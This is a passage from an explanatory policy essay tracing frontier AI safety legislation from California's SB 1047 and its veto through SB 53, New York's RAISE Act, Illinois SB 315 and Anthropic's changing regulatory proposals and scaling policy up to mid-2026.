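Some supporters of a strong law thought the amendments went too far. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog listed SB 1047 among several AI bills that legislators had weakened that month, and noted that the Attorney General could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe.

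Two weeks after Anthropic's July letter, and before the amendments, four prominent academics warned state leaders against removing the bill's basic measures. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it already relied on companies to assess their own risks and would not make them automatically liable for a catastrophe. They thought voluntary commitments were not enough because companies had such strong incentives to cut corners, and cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry regulate itself.

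Anthropic argued that liability works before a disaster as well as after it, because a company that expects to pay for a catastrophe will try to prevent one. It also thought developers were more likely than officials to know which precautions worked. The deterrent effect is plausible for a company that takes the risk seriously and has a lot to lose, but less so for one that considers catastrophe impossible and so doesn't expect to pay. Anthropic presented its plan as attractive to such sceptics, who could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but the public would share that peril. A catastrophe could also easily cost more than the responsible company is worth, in which case the threat of damages would be weaker than the harm justified.

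The academics also strongly endorsed the whistleblower protections that Anthropic wanted to narrow. Under the bill, employees could report any AI model that they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic feared that this broad wording would lead to leaks of trade secrets and complaints with little connection to catastrophic risk. It preferred to protect employees who reported false statements about an SSP or failures to follow it. With that change, the bill would not have protected an engineer at the company in the example who reported that the two-page plan was dangerously inadequate, because the company was following it. Warnings from employees would have been especially valuable because Anthropic also wanted to limit what the state could investigate before a disaster.

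Anthropic cautiously supported the bill, as Ghaffary (2024) reported when the Assembly passed it 41–9 on August 28. A supporter of SB 1047 could reasonably have wanted more from a company that thought the danger was near. But OpenAI and former US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill, and Anthropic's qualified support gave Newsom evidence that a frontier developer thought it could comply.

Opponents objected to regulating developers in this way at all. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), the venture capital firm also known as a16z, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that existing law prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks, so the state should punish people who commit such crimes instead of regulating the technology. It also argued that the bill was vague, that perjury charges would frighten developers, and that the rules would reach startups, several of which had raised well over $100 million.

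The amendments later addressed some of these objections by removing the perjury provision and setting a minimum cost for fine-tuned models. Other objections were weak from the start. A startup that raises $100 million does not necessarily spend that much on computing power for a single model. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, but the July text placed the main duties on those who trained one or fine-tuned one above the threshold. Anthropic's laptop argument counters the broader point about punishing criminals. If a developer can prevent a model from helping a terrorist, a law that applies only to the terrorist does not cover someone who could have stopped the attack.

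The amendments did not win over the country's largest business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber urged a veto in its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent the day after Anthropic's second letter, arguing that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. It also feared that developers of open-source models might find the requirements impossible to meet, which would deprive small businesses of cheap AI tools. Anthropic agreed that catastrophic risk might be best handled at the federal level but did not expect Congress to act soon enough. The Chamber had a stronger case on open models, because the final bill still expected developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause a critical harm, which is difficult once anyone can download the weights.

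### The veto and Amodei's second thoughts

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by their cost and computing power instead of the danger they posed. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

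Newsom's objections differed from Anthropic's. In his veto message, he did not mention injunctions or the rules for auditors, and Anthropic had welcomed the thresholds he criticized because they largely exempted smaller companies. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a state law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he thought any such law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

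Newsom's criticism of the threshold has some merit, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But a law that also covered small models would have burdened many more companies, which a16z feared this bill would do. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill, thanked Newsom for the veto. CalChamber (2024) said the bill "missed the mark" and would have stifled innovation.

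In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 and had been wrestling with a dilemma in his letters. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them, so a law written too early might impose pointless work and miss the largest risks. He said this had happened repeatedly with Anthropic's own policies. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements, the ones that mattered little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A law with the same flaws would be much harder to change than a company policy.

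By then, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed having qualified outsiders test the most powerful models and letting the government block a release if it found the risks unacceptable. This is a form of pre-harm enforcement, and he asked for it slightly sooner than the two to three years the August letter suggested.

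## What did "The case for targeted regulation" propose, and what happened in the eighteen months it gave governments?

Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation* on October 31, 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The paper set out what Anthropic wanted from the next attempt at regulation and urged governments to act within eighteen months, by April 30, 2026. As in March, Anthropic feared that delay would lead to rushed rules.

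"The case for targeted regulation" urged governments to act soon because models were improving quickly. On SWE-bench, a test of real coding problems, scores had risen from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% a year later. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to the 81.2% that human experts score. Models have kept improving since then, and by June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

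High scores don't prove that a model can help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic didn't claim they did. It thought frontier models gave would-be weapons makers only a small advantage over existing software and the internet, but that the advantage was growing rapidly. About a year earlier, it had warned of real risks in cybersecurity and CBRN weapons within two to three years. The cybersecurity forecast held up well. In 2026, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, and that serious biological risks might soon follow.

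### Three elements and two gaps

Anthropic wanted any law to have three elements:

1. **Transparency.** Companies would have to publish a policy like the RSP, along with risk evaluations of each new generation of models. There would be "some mechanism" to check that what they published was accurate.
2. **Incentives for better safety and security.** A company could satisfy a transparency rule by publishing a very weak plan, so the law should also give it a reason to write a good one.
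3. **Simplicity and focus.** The law should be easy to understand and impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The August letter to Newsom had a similar list: transparent safety practices, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. The main change was in the incentives. During the summer, Anthropic had relied on liability after a catastrophe, but in October it offered three options. Regulators could name the threats that a plan must address and leave the details to companies. They could set standards for the plans, which was close to what Anthropic had resisted in SB 1047. Or they could compare companies' plans and hold to account any company that fell obviously below best practice.

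Anthropic did not choose between these options or specify who would check companies' statements. It said it wanted a proposal that enough interested parties could support, which SB 1047 had not been. That is a sensible political aim, but it left the post too vague for a legislator to draft from, because a law with token fines and a law with demanding standards could both fit the description.

The proposal also suited Anthropic commercially. Anthropic already had an RSP and the staff to run it, so complying with a law based on RSPs would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to examine the details closely.

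### Models or uses, Congress or the states

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI. Anthropic argued that regulating uses makes little sense for a general chatbot, because the same product can summarise a document or, in principle, help with an attack. Many business products let users interact with the underlying model. That model is the easiest thing for a regulator to track, because building it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

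The argument from generality is strong for catastrophic misuse, because terrorists don't disclose how they plan to use a product. It is weaker for harms such as unfair hiring decisions, which depend mainly on how a model is used, and Anthropic accepted that rules for particular uses might suit some business products. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter against a later New York bill, makes the opposing case. The coalition wanted lawmakers to target specific misuse and enforce existing laws, because it expected broad rules for models to discourage companies from offering their best tools.

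The argument from cost is weaker. In 2025, CalChamber and two technology trade groups cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers could build powerful and potentially risky models, which a law that applied only to big companies would miss. Experts Newsom appointed after the veto made the same point about thresholds based on a developer's size.

Anthropic preferred a federal law because it would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the country's position in international negotiations. But, as with SB 1047, it doubted that Congress would act quickly enough and wanted state laws as a backstop, which a federal law could later override. The risk of relying on state laws was that companies would face different rules in each state.

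### What governments did

Anthropic was right to worry that Congress would act too slowly. In 2025, Congress had still passed no safety rules for frontier models when it considered a ten-year freeze on state regulation of AI. Amodei opposed the freeze in a *New York Times* essay that June and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Lawmakers removed the freeze from the budget bill, according to Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025).

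A White House executive order in late 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override those laws. When Anthropic's eighteen months ended, there was still no federal statute on frontier AI safety.

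By then, California had passed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a plan like an RSP. They must also publish a risk report for each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

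In *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the legislature's own analysts called this "a very light-touch approach". Their analysis shows that by September 5 lawmakers had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later. It praised the principle of "trust but verify" and asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It did not ask lawmakers to restore the audits, although in 2024 it had wanted some way to verify what companies published.

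New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside review, MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported. Jack Clark criticised the bill's definitions as too broad or unclear and called it "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for training.

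Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators amend it, and that Anthropic supported it at that point. The final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, mostly adopts California's language and thresholds. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies some differences, including a deadline of only 72 hours for developers to report an incident and a new state office that can write further rules. That power is close to the one Anthropic had wanted regulators to have in California.

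The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on May 29, 2026, a month after the eighteen months ended. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The act repeats most of the California template and adds a yearly independent audit. It lets auditors see unredacted documents, forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result.

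Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315. Legislators amended it to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and protecting confidential information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the audits. Less than two years earlier, an Anthropic employee had doubted that any organisation could audit the company's compliance with its RSP.

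| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025, final version March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Main duties begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Transparency | Yes, without independent audits | Yes, without independent audits | Yes, with yearly audits |
| Incentives for better plans | Weak. Fines up to $1 million | Weak. Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Somewhat stronger. The same fines as New York, plus published audit findings |
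| Simplicity and focus | Yes | Mostly, but adds filings on who owns the company | Mostly, but adds ownership filings, fees and audits |

On April 30, 2026, one state law was in force and another had been enacted but had not yet taken effect. Both required transparency, but neither did much about the second element, incentives for better safety practices. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The laws also punish a company for breaking its own plan but set no minimum standard for how protective the plan must be, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. Anthropic had warned about weak plans in 2024.

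The Illinois audits only partly solve this problem. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could do everything in its framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release a risky model. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, also quoted the industry group TechNet, which objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Auditors can check fairly objectively whether a company kept its promises, but if they check only that, they will miss bad promises. To judge whether a model is safe, they would need standards that don't yet exist.

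The state laws that served as a backstop worked better than their opponents had feared. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three laws had become a national standard in practice, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Companies still have to deal with three agencies and two reporting deadlines, but not with fifty conflicting regimes.

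### What happened to the prototype

In the October 2024 post, Anthropic described RSPs as a prototype for regulation and said it was "fundamentally convinced" that companies could comply with them and remain competitive. Earlier versions of Anthropic's own RSP had implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, sixteen months after the post, dropped that commitment.

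The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025. The second includes protecting model weights against hackers working for the most capable states. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it will grade itself.

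Anthropic justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as planned. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Anthropic observed that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

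Under the old policy, this uncertainty also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI's analysts accepted this argument and thought it better to admit the limits than to keep a promise that Anthropic would not honour. They noted that since 2024 an escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic had let people believe that the pause was binding. The analysts also worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. They argued that if the problem really was collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

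Other critics were harsher. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He considered the *Wall Street Journal*'s description of Anthropic as dialling back its safety commitments under competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without the involvement of regulators.

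Anthropic can fairly claim some successes. Its RSP led it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and the state laws now require similar frameworks. But lawmakers copied the prototype's requirement that companies publish a plan and left out its requirement that they stop, which Anthropic itself no longer promises to do. Its 2024 claim that companies could comply and stay competitive held for ASL-3, but by its own account may not hold for the stronger safeguards that more dangerous models would need.

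This does not show that a pause rule would fail as law, because a law that bound every developer would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own rule. The tests would be no clearer, though, and a regulator with inconclusive results would still have to decide whether the company must prove that a model is safe or the state must prove that it is dangerous.

### Beyond transparency

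In June 2026, Anthropic published a legislative proposal that went much further than the three state laws. Amodei thought transparency laws had been a useful first step because the evidence they produced could guide later rules. But he also thought early government action was now at least a year behind AI's progress. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before airlines can fly them.

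Under the proposal, models above a computing threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. The government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

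This filled both gaps in the 2024 post. Outsiders would verify companies' claims, and a company that neglected safety could lose the right to sell its model. But a power to block releases does little about a model that a company uses only internally, for example to automate its own research.

Amodei thought stricter rules might be needed, perhaps relatively soon, because the most powerful systems might come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and threaten humanity as a whole. But he did not want to write rules for that danger yet, because designing them was as hard as designing his current proposals had been in 2024.

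Established companies can afford mandatory tests more easily than new ones can, so the proposal could also protect Anthropic from competition. But the power to block a release would threaten the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The effect on Anthropic and its competitors would depend largely on who set the computing threshold and who chose the testers.

The White House had meanwhile moved some way towards Anthropic's position. On June 2, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it issued an executive order on advanced AI, which Amodei saw as an incremental step towards a greater role for government. Anthropic's proposal went further than the order. Wilson Sonsini judged the Illinois law broader and more burdensome than what the administration appeared to want from the states, particularly because of its audits, but thought it far from clear that the federal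 government would challenge it.

TechNet objected to the Illinois audits because no national standards existed for them. Mandatory testing would make that objection more pressing, because the testers in Anthropic's proposal would have to judge how dangerous a model is, which is harder than checking whether a company has complied with the law, as auditors in Illinois must do.
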